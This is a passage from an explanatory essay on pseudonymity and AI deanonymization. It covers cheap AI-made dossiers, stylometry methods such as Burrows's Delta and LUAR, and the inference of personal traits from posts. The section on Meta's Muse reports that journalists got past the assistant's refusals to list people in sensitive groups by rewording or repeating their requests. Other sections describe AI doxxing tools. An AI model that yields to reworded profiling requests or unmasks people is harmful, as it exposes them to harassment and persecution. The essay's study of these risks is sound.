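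Facebook's dispute with users over names peaked in September 2014, when it suspended drag performers who used their stage names after one user reported several hundred accounts as fake. Native Americans also lost access because Facebook doubted their names. Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, apologised that October and said that people could use the name they went by in everyday life, whether or not it was their legal one. In December 2015 the company kept the underlying rule but began testing a process that required people to give more detail when they reported a name, and allowed the account holder to explain special circumstances such as stalking.

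These disputes support pseudonyms more directly than they support rotation. The drag performers wanted to keep names that people already knew, which is also what advocates of lasting accounts want. But the mass reporting on Facebook showed that hostile users can use an identity rule against the people who most need an exception.

### Ban evaders and liars

Separate accounts also help people who behave badly. A banned user can come back under a new name. One student told Wohn and colleagues that he had more than 15 accounts, used them to vote for his own posts, and planned to write a script to automate the voting. One of Reagle's interviewees invented stories for relationship and legal advice forums when bored at work, then deleted them because anyone who read the history would see that they were fiction.

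Defenders of rotation can reply that some of these abuses don't depend on it. Somebody who votes for himself needs several accounts at once, while a person who rotates can use one at a time, so a site can forbid simultaneous accounts and still allow rotation. The bored storyteller used a single account and relied on deletion. People who rotate honestly also face a newcomer's disadvantages after each change.

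Ban evasion is a harder objection to answer, because ban evaders and honest rotators are both trying to leave a record behind. Defenders can argue that a simple rule against new accounts mainly restrains people who follow rules, which banned users are less likely to do. The strength of this argument depends partly on how many new accounts belong to ban evaders and how many to honest rotators, which can't be determined from these studies. They were mostly based on self-declared throwaways or interviews with volunteers, and ban evaders have good reason not to declare their accounts or volunteer. To let Ines start again while keeping banned users out, a site would need a way to recognise banned users without connecting everybody else's accounts.

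## The case that cheap investigation has ended protection by obscurity, and the sceptics' answer

People developed the arguments for lasting accounts and for rotation when strangers rarely investigated anyone. Few people would have spent days piecing together the life of a veterinary nurse like Ines. Some researchers now argue that this practical obscurity protected most people, whatever they did with their accounts, and that AI has removed it.

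### When an investigation is worth its price

Suppose that a searcher gains V from a successful investigation, succeeds with probability p, and pays c for each attempt. On average, the attempt pays off if

p × V > c

A hypothetical fraudster could make $500 from a good dossier on Ines, because it would let him write her a convincing message about her brother's wedding. Half of his attempts produce a usable dossier, so each attempt is worth $250 to him on average. Hiring a professional investigator for 30 hours at $72 an hour would cost $2,160, leaving him $1,910 worse off. If an AI agent does the same work for $100, he comes out $150 ahead, so Ines becomes worth investigating even though she has done nothing differently.

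At those prices and that success rate, the value at which a target becomes worth investigating drops from $4,320 to $200. Fugitives and celebrities were already above the higher figure. The people newly at risk are those whose secrets are worth between $200 and $4,320 to somebody, probably including a great many who have never thought of themselves as targets.

Lower prices also change how a searcher picks targets. With $1 million, an agency could pay for about 460 investigations at the old price, so it would need a reason to suspect each person first. At $100 each, it could investigate 10,000 people, perhaps everyone who signed a petition, and decide afterwards which were interesting. A former partner may not be thinking about profit. He might always have been willing to spend weeks looking for Ines, but lacked the skill to do it and the money to hire someone who could.

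A searcher who has only a pseudonym must first find the person's name. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 per profile on this step. If an attempt costs $4 and one in ten succeeds, each name costs $40 on average, and adding a $100 dossier brings the total to $140. If only one in a hundred succeeds, the total is $500, not counting any money spent on dossiers about the wrong people. The cost argument therefore applies to pseudonymous users only to the extent that searchers can find their names.

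### A dossier for a hundred dollars

The prices in this example come from *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of the argument so far. The researchers built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026) gives many of the details in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The agent starts with a person's name and enough information to distinguish them from others with the same name. It then searches social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. It had no access to closed government or company systems.

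The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost around $100 to produce. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full and answered a questionnaire rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11.

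The volunteers' median estimate of how long a person would need to produce something comparable was 30 hours. That would cost about $2,200 at the rates the study's professional investigators charged, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Another 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. The 30-hour figure is rough, because the volunteers were guessing about dossiers on themselves and presumably had little experience of investigating people.

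A second experiment compared costs more directly. The researchers hired three professional private investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering such things as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services, and spent about four hours on each person. Antipov gives the scores and the average spending. The last column divides the spending by the average number of correct answers per person:

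| | Average cost per person | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | about $2 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7 |

The first two rows show the study's main result, that the agent matched the investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The agent got the easy answers first. As spending rose from $16 to $70, each further correct answer cost about $19, still less than half the average cost of the investigators' answers. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

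The sample was small, with seven people and three investigators, and the rules favoured the agent because the investigators couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources, as they might on a real case. The result is therefore about online research, where a large difference in price would remain even if the figures were off by a fair amount.

### What the agent found, and what it got wrong

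The agent found some things that the volunteers had tried to hide. It worked out the dates of one volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner and found that they overlapped. 爱范儿 reports that the volunteer confirmed the affair and had thought it well hidden. Another was sure that his home address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. Other dossiers mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, an unpublicised family tie to a senior military officer, and a father who had gone missing years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know.

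Paleka and colleagues report that the agent went beyond ordinary web searches. It guessed subdomains, the addresses of separate sections of a website, until it found ones that existed, and it inferred people's time zones from Git commits, the records programmers create when they save changes to their code. Some of the information came from posts by relatives and acquaintances, which the volunteers could not have prevented by being careful themselves.

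Only 27% of those surveyed thought the information could do serious harm to them or people close to them, although people with dangerous secrets may have been less likely to volunteer. When asked about AI assistants in general, 42% said the assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help.

According to Antipov, nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers, and a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% impossible to settle. In one case the agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating his achievements, an accusation he said could end a career. 爱范儿 adds that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused significant harm. At these rates, a dossier with 300 separate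 claims would contain about nine false ones, of which about one could cause significant harm. A reader who had confirmed most of the other claims would have little reason to doubt it.

All the volunteers were named people, so the study measures profiling, not how often an agent can unmask a pseudonym. The agent did connect some volunteers to anonymous accounts, including one long-used account, which suggests that an employer who knows Ines's name might find her account on the debt forum. But the reports don't include a success rate, and the study is little evidence of whether a stranger could identify her from her username alone.

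### Who has used such tools

Anyone with a suitable assistant can now run some of these searches. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal AI agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026) describes a two-day test by journalists at Hunterbrook, who asked Muse for people in sensitive groups, such as transgender teachers at state schools, Iranian dissidents, immigration officers, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in US states that ban them. Each request returned 10 to 100 accounts. Muse searched posts, comments and current and former usernames, and sometimes used the wider web to add a full name or an employer.

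In one case Muse named a person whose identity news reports had withheld for fear of persecution. In another it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It also matched a private Instagram profile to a real person using the profile's username and information on the open web. These are individual successes, and the article does not include a count of the listed people who actually belonged to the groups.

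This search starts from a trait rather than a name or an account. Someone who wants to harass a transgender teacher doesn't need to know of one already, and a single request can turn up dozens of possible victims, so each takes little effort to find. Other companies' assistants can't easily do the same, because Meta doesn't offer outsiders a general search of Facebook and Instagram posts.

Muse sometimes refused, citing the risk of profiling or persecution, but the journalists could get round this by rewording the request slightly or, in several tests, by repeating it. Meta's terms forbid using its AI to violate privacy or carry out surveillance. Refusal rates also vary between companies' models, so a searcher can choose the one that refuses least. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested models on 30 consenting computer scientists and found that Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70% of requests while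 DeepSeek V3 refused none.

Hunterbrook's journalists were looking for flaws, but users of the imageboard Soyjak Party wanted to expose people. *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by Open Measures, which monitors online extremism. The investigation found discussions of at least three AI tools for doxxing, which means publishing someone's identity or private details without their consent. The tools, which had appeared since October 2025, connected existing language models to databases of leaked information, so a user could enter a name and get back email addresses, accounts, IP addresses and locations.

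Users tried the first tool on real targets and suggested features, which its maker gradually added. In March 2026 another user released what he called a fully autonomous doxxing agent, with instructions for the model to act as a private detective. He said it could produce a complete dossier from one request. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals, and mentions of the tools on the harassment forum Kiwi Farms and in a Discord channel. The reports are few, but they show that people have already used such tools on others without their consent. Forum members warned that the models could mix people up or invent details.

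The evidence about governments is more indirect. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge amounts of public and private data, and that AI can probably map relationships and identify targets. Privacy International inferred this from leaked documents, vaguely worded procurement requests and public statements, because the agencies work in secret. It also cites reports from early 2025 that the US government used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The government already knew who these people were, so this too is a case of profiling named people.

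A state may not need to analyse anybody's posts to unmask an account. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines US agencies identifying the people behind protest accounts from legally bought commercial data. In his scenario, having once connected a TikTok account to a shop for a discount is enough to identify a user. The scenario is invented, but it shows why someone worried about being identified by a government can't judge the danger from studies of text alone.

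### Whether only careless users are exposed

The security writer Davi Ottenheimer thinks Lermen and colleagues exaggerated in their February 2026 study. In a flyingpenguin blog post, *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, he argues that they defeated only "casual pseudonymity". To check their results, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they could identify, so they used people who had publicly linked their Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn, and then they removed the links. Ottenheimer objects that such people weren't trying to hide, and compares them to somebody who wears an orange vest in a forest and expects not to be seen.

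Lermen and colleagues concede that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the share of people they found may be too high. They also agree with Ottenheimer that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the change is in the cost of investigating. He presents this as a reason for calm, because researchers have known about the underlying weakness since 2008. But a fall in cost is enough to put people at risk if they were safe only because investigating them was too expensive.

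A reader called Jane, commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), suggested that somebody who has worked hard to stay anonymous is probably still safe, and that little has changed for high-value targets, who already had to be careful. The change affects people whom nobody would previously have paid to investigate. On this reading, Ottenheimer and the researchers are largely talking about different groups.

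They still disagree about how many people could join the careful group. Ottenheimer points out that whistleblowers and the newsrooms that protect them already plan for an adversary who profiles them, and treat an online persona as something to construct. Such care is hard to sustain. Suppose that Ines lets slip an identifying detail in only one post in 1,000. Her chance of writing 2,000 posts without a slip is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. She also has to know in advance that she needs to be this careful, and a woman who mentions abortion pills while they are legal in her state may not know that.

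Ottenheimer proposes lying as an easier defence. He argues that if a user adds a few false locations and some inconsistent details about work, a model can no longer tell a real match from a false one, and the method's results collapse. In the inequality, this lowers p with almost no effort from the user. He fairly criticises the researchers for not testing what happens when even 5% of the candidate pool does this, but he offers no test of his own.

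According to 爱范儿, one volunteer in the December study planted false details about himself. He thanked an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, and changed his year of birth and home town on social media and the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared its sources and wrote in the dossier that he was deliberately obscuring his details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking on her used just 5% more of the agent's budget.

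That is a poor result for the defence, but it comes from one person whose name the agent already knew, so the agent could check his false birth year against other records. If Ines says on a pseudonymous account that she lives in another city, a searcher may have no record to check that against until they find her real name. A consistent lie might therefore protect a pseudonym better than the contradictions that Ottenheimer recommends. It would also make her less useful to other beekeepers, because her advice on when to feed bees would suit a different climate from the one she claims.

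### What a probable match is worth

Other sceptics accept that AI can produce a likely name but doubt that this does much damage. Another commenter on Schneier on Security, Tony, wrote that a language model can't prove beyond reasonable doubt that two posts came from the same person, so its output is no use for convicting anybody. Viliam similarly suggested that an employer might hesitate to fire him over an account he denied owning.

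How much this helps depends on what the searcher loses by accusing the wrong person. Call this loss L. Acting on a match then pays off on average if

p × V − (1 − p) × L > c

where p is now the probability that the match is right. Suppose that an employer would gain $2,000 by dismissing the writer of an embarrassing post, but would lose $50,000 in court if it dismissed somebody else. At 95% confidence its expected result is 0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 50,000, a loss of $600, so it shouldn't act even if the search was free. At 98% it would gain $960. Deniability gives Ines real protection from this employer, though a modest improvement in the method would remove it.

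It gives her much less protection from an employer that can decline to renew her contract without giving a reason, and almost none from a harasser, for whom L is close to zero. On Soyjak Party, people used the tools despite the warnings about invented details. A wrong match may even be worse in these cases, because the victim is a bystander who does not know why strangers are threatening her.

A searcher may also be able to confirm a probable match. Tony himself thought that an AI match might one day persuade a judge to issue a search warrant, or a grand jury to indict, since both require less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A warrant could then give investigators the platform's records. Employers and former partners can often check a name against what they already know. For all these searchers, the AI only has to narrow thousands of people down to a few they can check.

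Denial doesn't undo publicity either. The *New York Times* used AI techniques to argue that Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, was probably the British computer scientist Adam Back. Back has denied it, as James Harkin, director of London's Centre for Investigative Journalism, notes in Skai.gr's *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργεί το δικαίωμα στην ανωνυμία* (2026). Readers may well believe him, but whether or not the newspaper was right, his name is now attached to the question of who Nakamoto is.

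### What each side would have to show

People who think protection by obscurity has ended have good evidence that investigating a named person is now cheap. To extend the claim to pseudonyms, they would have to show that linking an account to a name works on people who made some effort to hide, that it works often enough to keep the price low, and that it wrongly identifies few bystanders when most accounts have no match to find. Evidence of large-scale use is also thin. The public cases include journalists' tests, a handful of dossiers on an imageboard and inferences about secretive agencies, although the heaviest users would have little reason to publish figures.

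Sceptics would have to show that ordinary people can stay careful enough for years while holding jobs and having friends and relatives who also post. If their argument relies on false details, they need to test such details against current agents, using accounts that the agents can't already link to their owners. If it relies on deniability, they need to explain how deniability helps someone whose adversary doesn't care about proof.

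## Can writing style alone link two accounts?

If Ines opens a new account and never again mentions bees, animals or her city, a searcher would have to go by how she writes. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers who re-identified Netflix subscribers, illustrates this in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) with "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Comparing those proportions typically gives less than one bit of information about the writer, so a searcher has to combine many such habits. In the early 1960s the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used this kind of evidence to work out which of a few candidates had written the disputed Federalist papers, a set of American political essays. Someone looking for Ines would have to consider everyone on a forum.

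### Burrows's Delta

The best-known method is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows proposed in 2002 for literary texts. It starts with the most common words in the whole collection, such as "the" and "but", which people use whatever their subject. For each account, the searcher works out p, the share of its words that are, say, "but". The next step is to compare this with the population, using the mean share μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much accounts usually differ:

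z = (p − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means that the account uses the word more than average, by one standard deviation. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give the distance between two texts as the average gap between their z-scores over n words:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ |z₁ − z₂|

Here is the calculation for Ines's old and new accounts, with invented rates per 1,000 words:

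| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Old account | New account | z, old | z, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 8 | 42 | 44 | −1.00 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| but | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| because | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −1.50 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The three gaps add up to 1.5, so their average, Δ, is 0.5. A stranger who used the three words 54, 5 and 2.4 times per 1,000 words would be 1.83 away from the old account. The accounts differ by 2 uses of "the" and only 0.6 uses of "because", but the second difference is more telling because people vary less in how often they write "because". Standardising accounts for this. A common variant, Cosine Delta, ignores the overall size of the z-scores and compares the direction of the two lists, meaning the pattern of overused and underused words.

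Three words are far too few in practice, and short texts give unreliable results however many different words the searcher counts. Suppose a throwaway account contains 100 words. If "because" appears once, its rate is 10 per 1,000 words and its z-score is 10. If it doesn't appear, the z-score is −2.5. Neither score is much evidence of how the person usually writes. In 10,000 words, an average writer would use "because" about 20 times, and chance would typically move the z-score by only about half a point.

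The task also affects what a searcher can conclude from the stylistic distance between texts. Attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text, so the searcher can pick the closest. Verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, which requires a threshold. Ines's accounts are 0.5 apart, but that is weak evidence if many pairs of strangers are just as close. Finding a rotated account usually involves both, because the closest candidate may be a stranger if the right account isn't in the pool.

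### A hundred thousand blogs

For decades researchers tested stylometry on small groups of authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number from about 300 to 100,000. They reduced each blog post to about 1,200 measurements, such as the frequency of capitalised words and the number of words that occur exactly once. To keep topic out of the measurements, they counted no individual words except function words like "of" and "although". A program then learned what distinguished each blogger's posts from everybody else's.

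In the main test, the researchers removed three posts from a blog and used a program to identify which of the 100,000 blogs the posts came from. Its top guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. Bloggers had an average of 20 known posts; for those with 40 to 50, the top guess was right 30% to 35% of the time. When the program guessed only if its confidence was high, over 80% of its guesses were right, and it still identified about 10% of the bloggers.

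But three posts from one blog share a purpose and a tone, and often come from the same period of the author's life. So the researchers ran a harder test with about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on a Google profile. Given one blog of a pair, the program picked out the other about 12% of the time. That is 12,000 times better than chance but clearly worse than the earlier 20%, even though the program had a whole blog to compare instead of three posts. Its confident guesses were right just over half the time. In both tests the pool always included the right blog, which isn't guaranteed in a real search.

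### Hacker News and LessWrong

Ines's old and new accounts would probably be on the same forum, which makes linking them easier than matching a political blog to a cookery blog. The maker of the 2022 Hacker News tool that set off the argument about deleting old comments, costco (2022), said in *Show HN* that it took only a little Python and $8 to rent a server for a day. The program counted the 200 most common single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases, and did the same for sequences of one, two and three characters. For any given user, it then listed the 20 users with the most similar counts.

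Some people who tried it were alarmed. One said it had found all of his roughly ten old accounts. Another, who regularly abandons an account once it has enough upvotes, had four. A search for any one of them returned the other three in second, third and fourth place.

Others got equally convincing lists that were wrong. The site highlighted stronger matches, and one user with no other account found that 19 of his 20 were highlighted. Another user estimated that perhaps 30% of the highlighted matches were correct. costco explained that the site listed 20 names for everyone, whether or not they had a second account, and that a match alone wasn't evidence of one.

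The wrong matches often had an explanation. A Russian user's matches seemed to be Russian or at least Slavic. A mathematician matched another mathematician, possibly because both overuse technical words. One user's closest match was somebody he had recently argued with. They had quoted each other throughout, so the program may have counted each person's words as the other's.

In 2025 the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, rebuilt the tool using z-scores. At first his list of words to count was too long, and the program kept matching him with people who also wrote about Redis, the database he works on. Cutting the list to 350 words fixed this, and he found that the literature recommends between 150 and 500. To check the result, he split each user's comments into two sets and treated them as separate accounts. For most of the users he tried, a search for one set returned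 the other, often in first place.

Jeff Kaufman, who writes as jefftk, ran a similar check on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the effective altruism forum. *Linking Alt Accounts* (2023) reports that a program trained on half of the data consistently linked accounts in the other half. It also identified at least one secret alternate account he already knew of. He withheld the code and scores to protect the people involved, so others can't calculate an error rate.

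Splitting an account in two and matching the halves is an easy test, because both halves usually contain plenty of text and cover the same interests, and a match always exists. antirez warned that many real second accounts hold only a few comments, so most of the names on a list of matches will belong to strangers with a similar style. After grep_it (2025) posted the tool to Hacker News as *Reproducing Hacker News writing style fingerprinting*, antirez added that it didn't work very well for finding real duplicates. But a user who changes accounts every year or two replied that three of their top four matches were their own old accounts. Both comments may well be right, because someone who changes accounts once a year leaves much more text in each one than someone who opens a throwaway for one question.

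Style also changes over time. One user of the 2022 tool said his oldest account matched his other early ones, while his current account matched the later ones. If that is typical, a searcher would often do better to match each account to the next than to compare the newest directly with the oldest.

### Letting a model learn what style is

In all of these methods, a person decides what to count. Newer methods use a neural network to do this instead. The standard example is LUAR, introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021). It turns a collection of texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that should depend on who wrote them. It is trained contrastively, which *Layered Insights* (2025) describes as pulling the embeddings of texts by the same author closer together and pushing those of different authors apart. According to *Grammar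 as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), the most widely used version was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by one million users. It samples short passages from an author's texts and combines them into an embedding of 512 numbers.

The 2012 program had to learn each blogger separately, but LUAR can compare two accounts it has never seen because it has learned which differences between texts tend to distinguish one writer from another. This works considerably better than using features chosen by hand. In *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), a set of grammatical features did worse at verification than every neural model tested. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six such models on reviews by 2,114 authors and still chose LUAR as the best.

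Accuracy still depends heavily on the amount of text. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a pair of texts by one author scores higher than a pair by two different authors. Guessing gives 0.5. LUAR scored 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five, while a simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.54.

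An AUC of 0.96 describes a comparison with one stranger at a time. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) uses a Reddit test set with 111,396 candidate authors. If 4% of them scored higher than Ines, about 4,500 people would be ahead of her. At an AUC of 0.76, it would be about 27,000. These are averages, and a minority of very hard cases would raise them, so many authors would rank much closer to the top. Even so, a method can be excellent at verification and still be poor at finding one account in a large forum.

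It is also hard to tell how much of what LUAR has learned is style and how much is topic. If a beekeeper mentions bees in most of her comments, the word "bees" helps LUAR group her texts, and training rewards that just as it rewards picking up on her comma habits. Researchers can limit this by masking the words that carry the topic, as *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* does, but someone trying to find Ines has no reason to mask them.

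### Language models as judges

A large language model can also read two texts and judge whether one person wrote both. It can't read a whole forum at once, so Zhang and Zhang (2026) organised the comparisons as a knockout tournament in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*. They used it on anonymous peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, to look for other reviews by the same reviewer.

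The program first uses embeddings to narrow tens of thousands of reviews to the 2,000 most similar to the target. It then runs a tournament. In each round, it shuffles the reviews into groups of ten, and a model keeps the two in each group that seem most likely to share the target's author. This leaves 400 reviews after one round, 80 after two and 16 after three, when the tournament ends. Reviews earn points for each round they survive, with more points for later rounds. The program runs five tournaments with different groups and adds up the points, so one bad decision needn't eliminate the right review. Each tournament costs about $1 and takes two to three minutes.

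Nine reviewers supplied 25 test cases and checked the results themselves. In 28% of cases, at least one of the top five results was another of the reviewer's own reviews, and in 44% (11 cases) at least one of the top 20 was. Picking at random would have given rates of 0.03% and 0.13%. With only 25 cases, the true top-20 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

On blog posts by 1,500 people, the tournament put a post by the right author in the top 20 in 94% of cases. On emails by 174 employees of the energy company Enron, it did so in 88%. These figures need some adjustment because a search counts as a success if it returns any of the author's other texts, and each blogger had nine other posts and each employee had 49 other emails. Picking 20 emails at random would succeed about 11% of the time.

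The result also doesn't isolate style. The model was told to look at style, but it could read the full text, and reviewers tend to get papers in their own field, so subject matter could also have helped it match reviews. For emails, the instructions mentioned greetings, sign-offs and changes of topic. The result is good evidence that a model can link anonymous texts cheaply, but weaker evidence that it could link Ines's accounts if she wrote about a different subject on each.

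A different Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined the old approach with the new in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their method, SALA, measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that appear only once. It gives these figures and a description of the style to a language model, GPT-4.1, and asks how likely it is that two news articles have the same author.

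SALA did fairly well with one suspected journalist, who had written half of the test articles. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if both are perfect, was 0.67 with ten known articles by the suspect and 0.83 with 500. With 500 known articles per suspect, the score dropped to 0.60 for three suspects and 0.36 for ten.

When there was no suspect and the agent had to search the web for candidates, it never named the right journalist. When it used a database of journalists and their articles instead, its list of 20 candidates included the right person 78% of the time, but its top guess was right only 7.8% of the time. News articles are hard to attribute because journalists write in a similar formal register. When the model compared articles without measurements or a database, it kept concluding that the two styles differed significantly.

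### Names from a single passage

Some newer models seem to do much better with famous writers. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had turned off the memory feature, and a friend got the same result on his own computer. The columnist Megan McArdle got a similar result with 1,132 words of an unpublished novel, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

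These results are striking because they cross genres, and the application essay suggests that some writing habits last for many years. But the model may have used content as well as style. The essay was about competitive debating, and Piper acknowledges that the model could have reasoned from that. Its stated reasons were often nonsense, so they aren't reliable evidence of which clues it used. One reader suggested that the model guessed Piper partly because she is known for asking models to guess authors.

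Piper has published a lot under her own name. When she tried passages by friends who hadn't, the model failed to name them, but it sometimes named other people in their circle, including Piper. She thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. A wrong answer like this could still lead a searcher to the author's circle, and could get the wrong friend into trouble.

Results for less famous people are mixed. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, yet Opus 4.7 reliably identified him too. He later reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that Opus 4.8 refused more often and had not named him once. One writer commented that Opus 4.8 had recognised him from 500 words but failed on another of his texts that Opus 4.7 got right. Commenters disagreed about whether the newer model had lost the ability or avoided using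 it.

### Prompts without names

Piper worried that she could no longer talk to a chatbot anonymously. Some services promise this anonymity by passing on users' prompts without their names or IP addresses. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company behind the chatbot could still recognise users from conversations they had held under their own accounts.

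The researchers used two collections of real conversations: WildChat, which contains general conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, which contains programmers' conversations with coding agents. The median conversation has 45 words from the user in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and tried to match those conversations to earlier ones by known users. One method chose the known conversation with the most similar embedding. Some of the anonymous users had no earlier conversations, and the researchers set the threshold for declaring a match so that the program wrongly matched at most 10% of them.

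At that setting, the program identified 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers and up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 WildChat users who could be found. Random guessing identified no more than 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users. A user counted as identified if the program correctly matched even one of their conversations, which makes sense for privacy because one link may be enough to expose someone. Older histories were less useful than recent ones, which fits with people's writing, or what they write about, changing over time.

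The 10% error rate is optimistic. If WildChat had as many new users as users with a known history, wrong matches could be as common as right ones, and precision would be even lower if most users were new.

The difference between the two groups probably comes more from content than from style. A programmer may work on the same project for months and keep asking about the same code. The researchers had removed file paths, web addresses and the names of users and repositories, but that doesn't hide what the project is. They used a general-purpose embedding, which mostly captures meaning. Such embeddings did no better than chance at recognising a suspected journalist in the SALA tests, yet here they worked best on the programmers. On WildChat, counting four-character sequences worked about as well as the embedding. Rewriting the prompts in a different style did little to hide the users, which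 also suggests that the program relied mostly on what they talked about.

### What a searcher can do with style today

If Ines writes a great deal on one forum, changes accounts once a year and keeps her usual style, a searcher with a few dollars has a good chance of finding her old account near the top of a list of possible matches. The list alone can't confirm that the account is hers, because a search for someone with only one account produces a similar list. If she uses a throwaway account for one short question, there is very little text to compare. A model trained on a lot of her published work may still recognise a passage as hers, but few people have published as much as Piper.

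A short list of candidates can still help a searcher identify someone. Cutting 100,000 accounts to 20 gives the searcher about 12 bits of information if the right account is among them, compared with about 10 bits from knowing Ines's job. In the 2012 test, the right blog made the top 20 only about a third of the time. But once Ines is on such a list, if she mentions even one late shift at an animal clinic on her new account, a searcher who reads all 20 histories will probably know which one is hers.

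## Can what people say link an account to a person?

A searcher needs two texts by Ines to match her by style, but only one to match her by content, because other sources may record the same facts about her. If she mentions that she is a veterinary nurse, trained in another city, and looks after the hives behind a school, somebody can compare those facts with a clinic's staff page, a beekeeping club's newsletter, or her page on LinkedIn, a networking site where people post their careers under their real names. A single rare fact can also be stronger evidence than the style of thousands of words. Researchers who study style try to keep subject matter out of the comparison, but Lermen and colleagues treat it as their main evidence.

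### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

People often reveal a fact without stating it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about an intersection, writing "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre.

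To test how well language models can infer personal traits from what people write, Staab and colleagues took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from forums where people tend to mention personal details. They read the comments and recorded whichever of eight traits they could work out, using search engines and the forums' names to help. Nine language models then guessed the same traits from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does this work 240 times faster than a person, at a hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right after commercial software had masked the place names, so it wasn't just copying stated facts.

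These figures cover only traits that a human reader could find. Eight traits for each of 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the researchers were at least "quite certain" of 1,066, or about a quarter. They could not confirm that their answers were true.

Staab and colleagues chose the eight traits in advance, but another system, AutoProfiler, looks for any personal information. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built it from four cooperating agents and describe it in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. One agent plans the work, another collects a user's posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details, and the last merges them into a profile and resolves contradictions. In one example, the system worked out a user's height from his worry about fitting into a small sports car.

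Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It found about 86 traits per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 traits. The system had given about 98% of these a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the researchers agreed with all of those. But they could compare the traits only with what the users had written, so they could have missed an invented marriage from someone like the bored storyteller whom Reagle interviewed.

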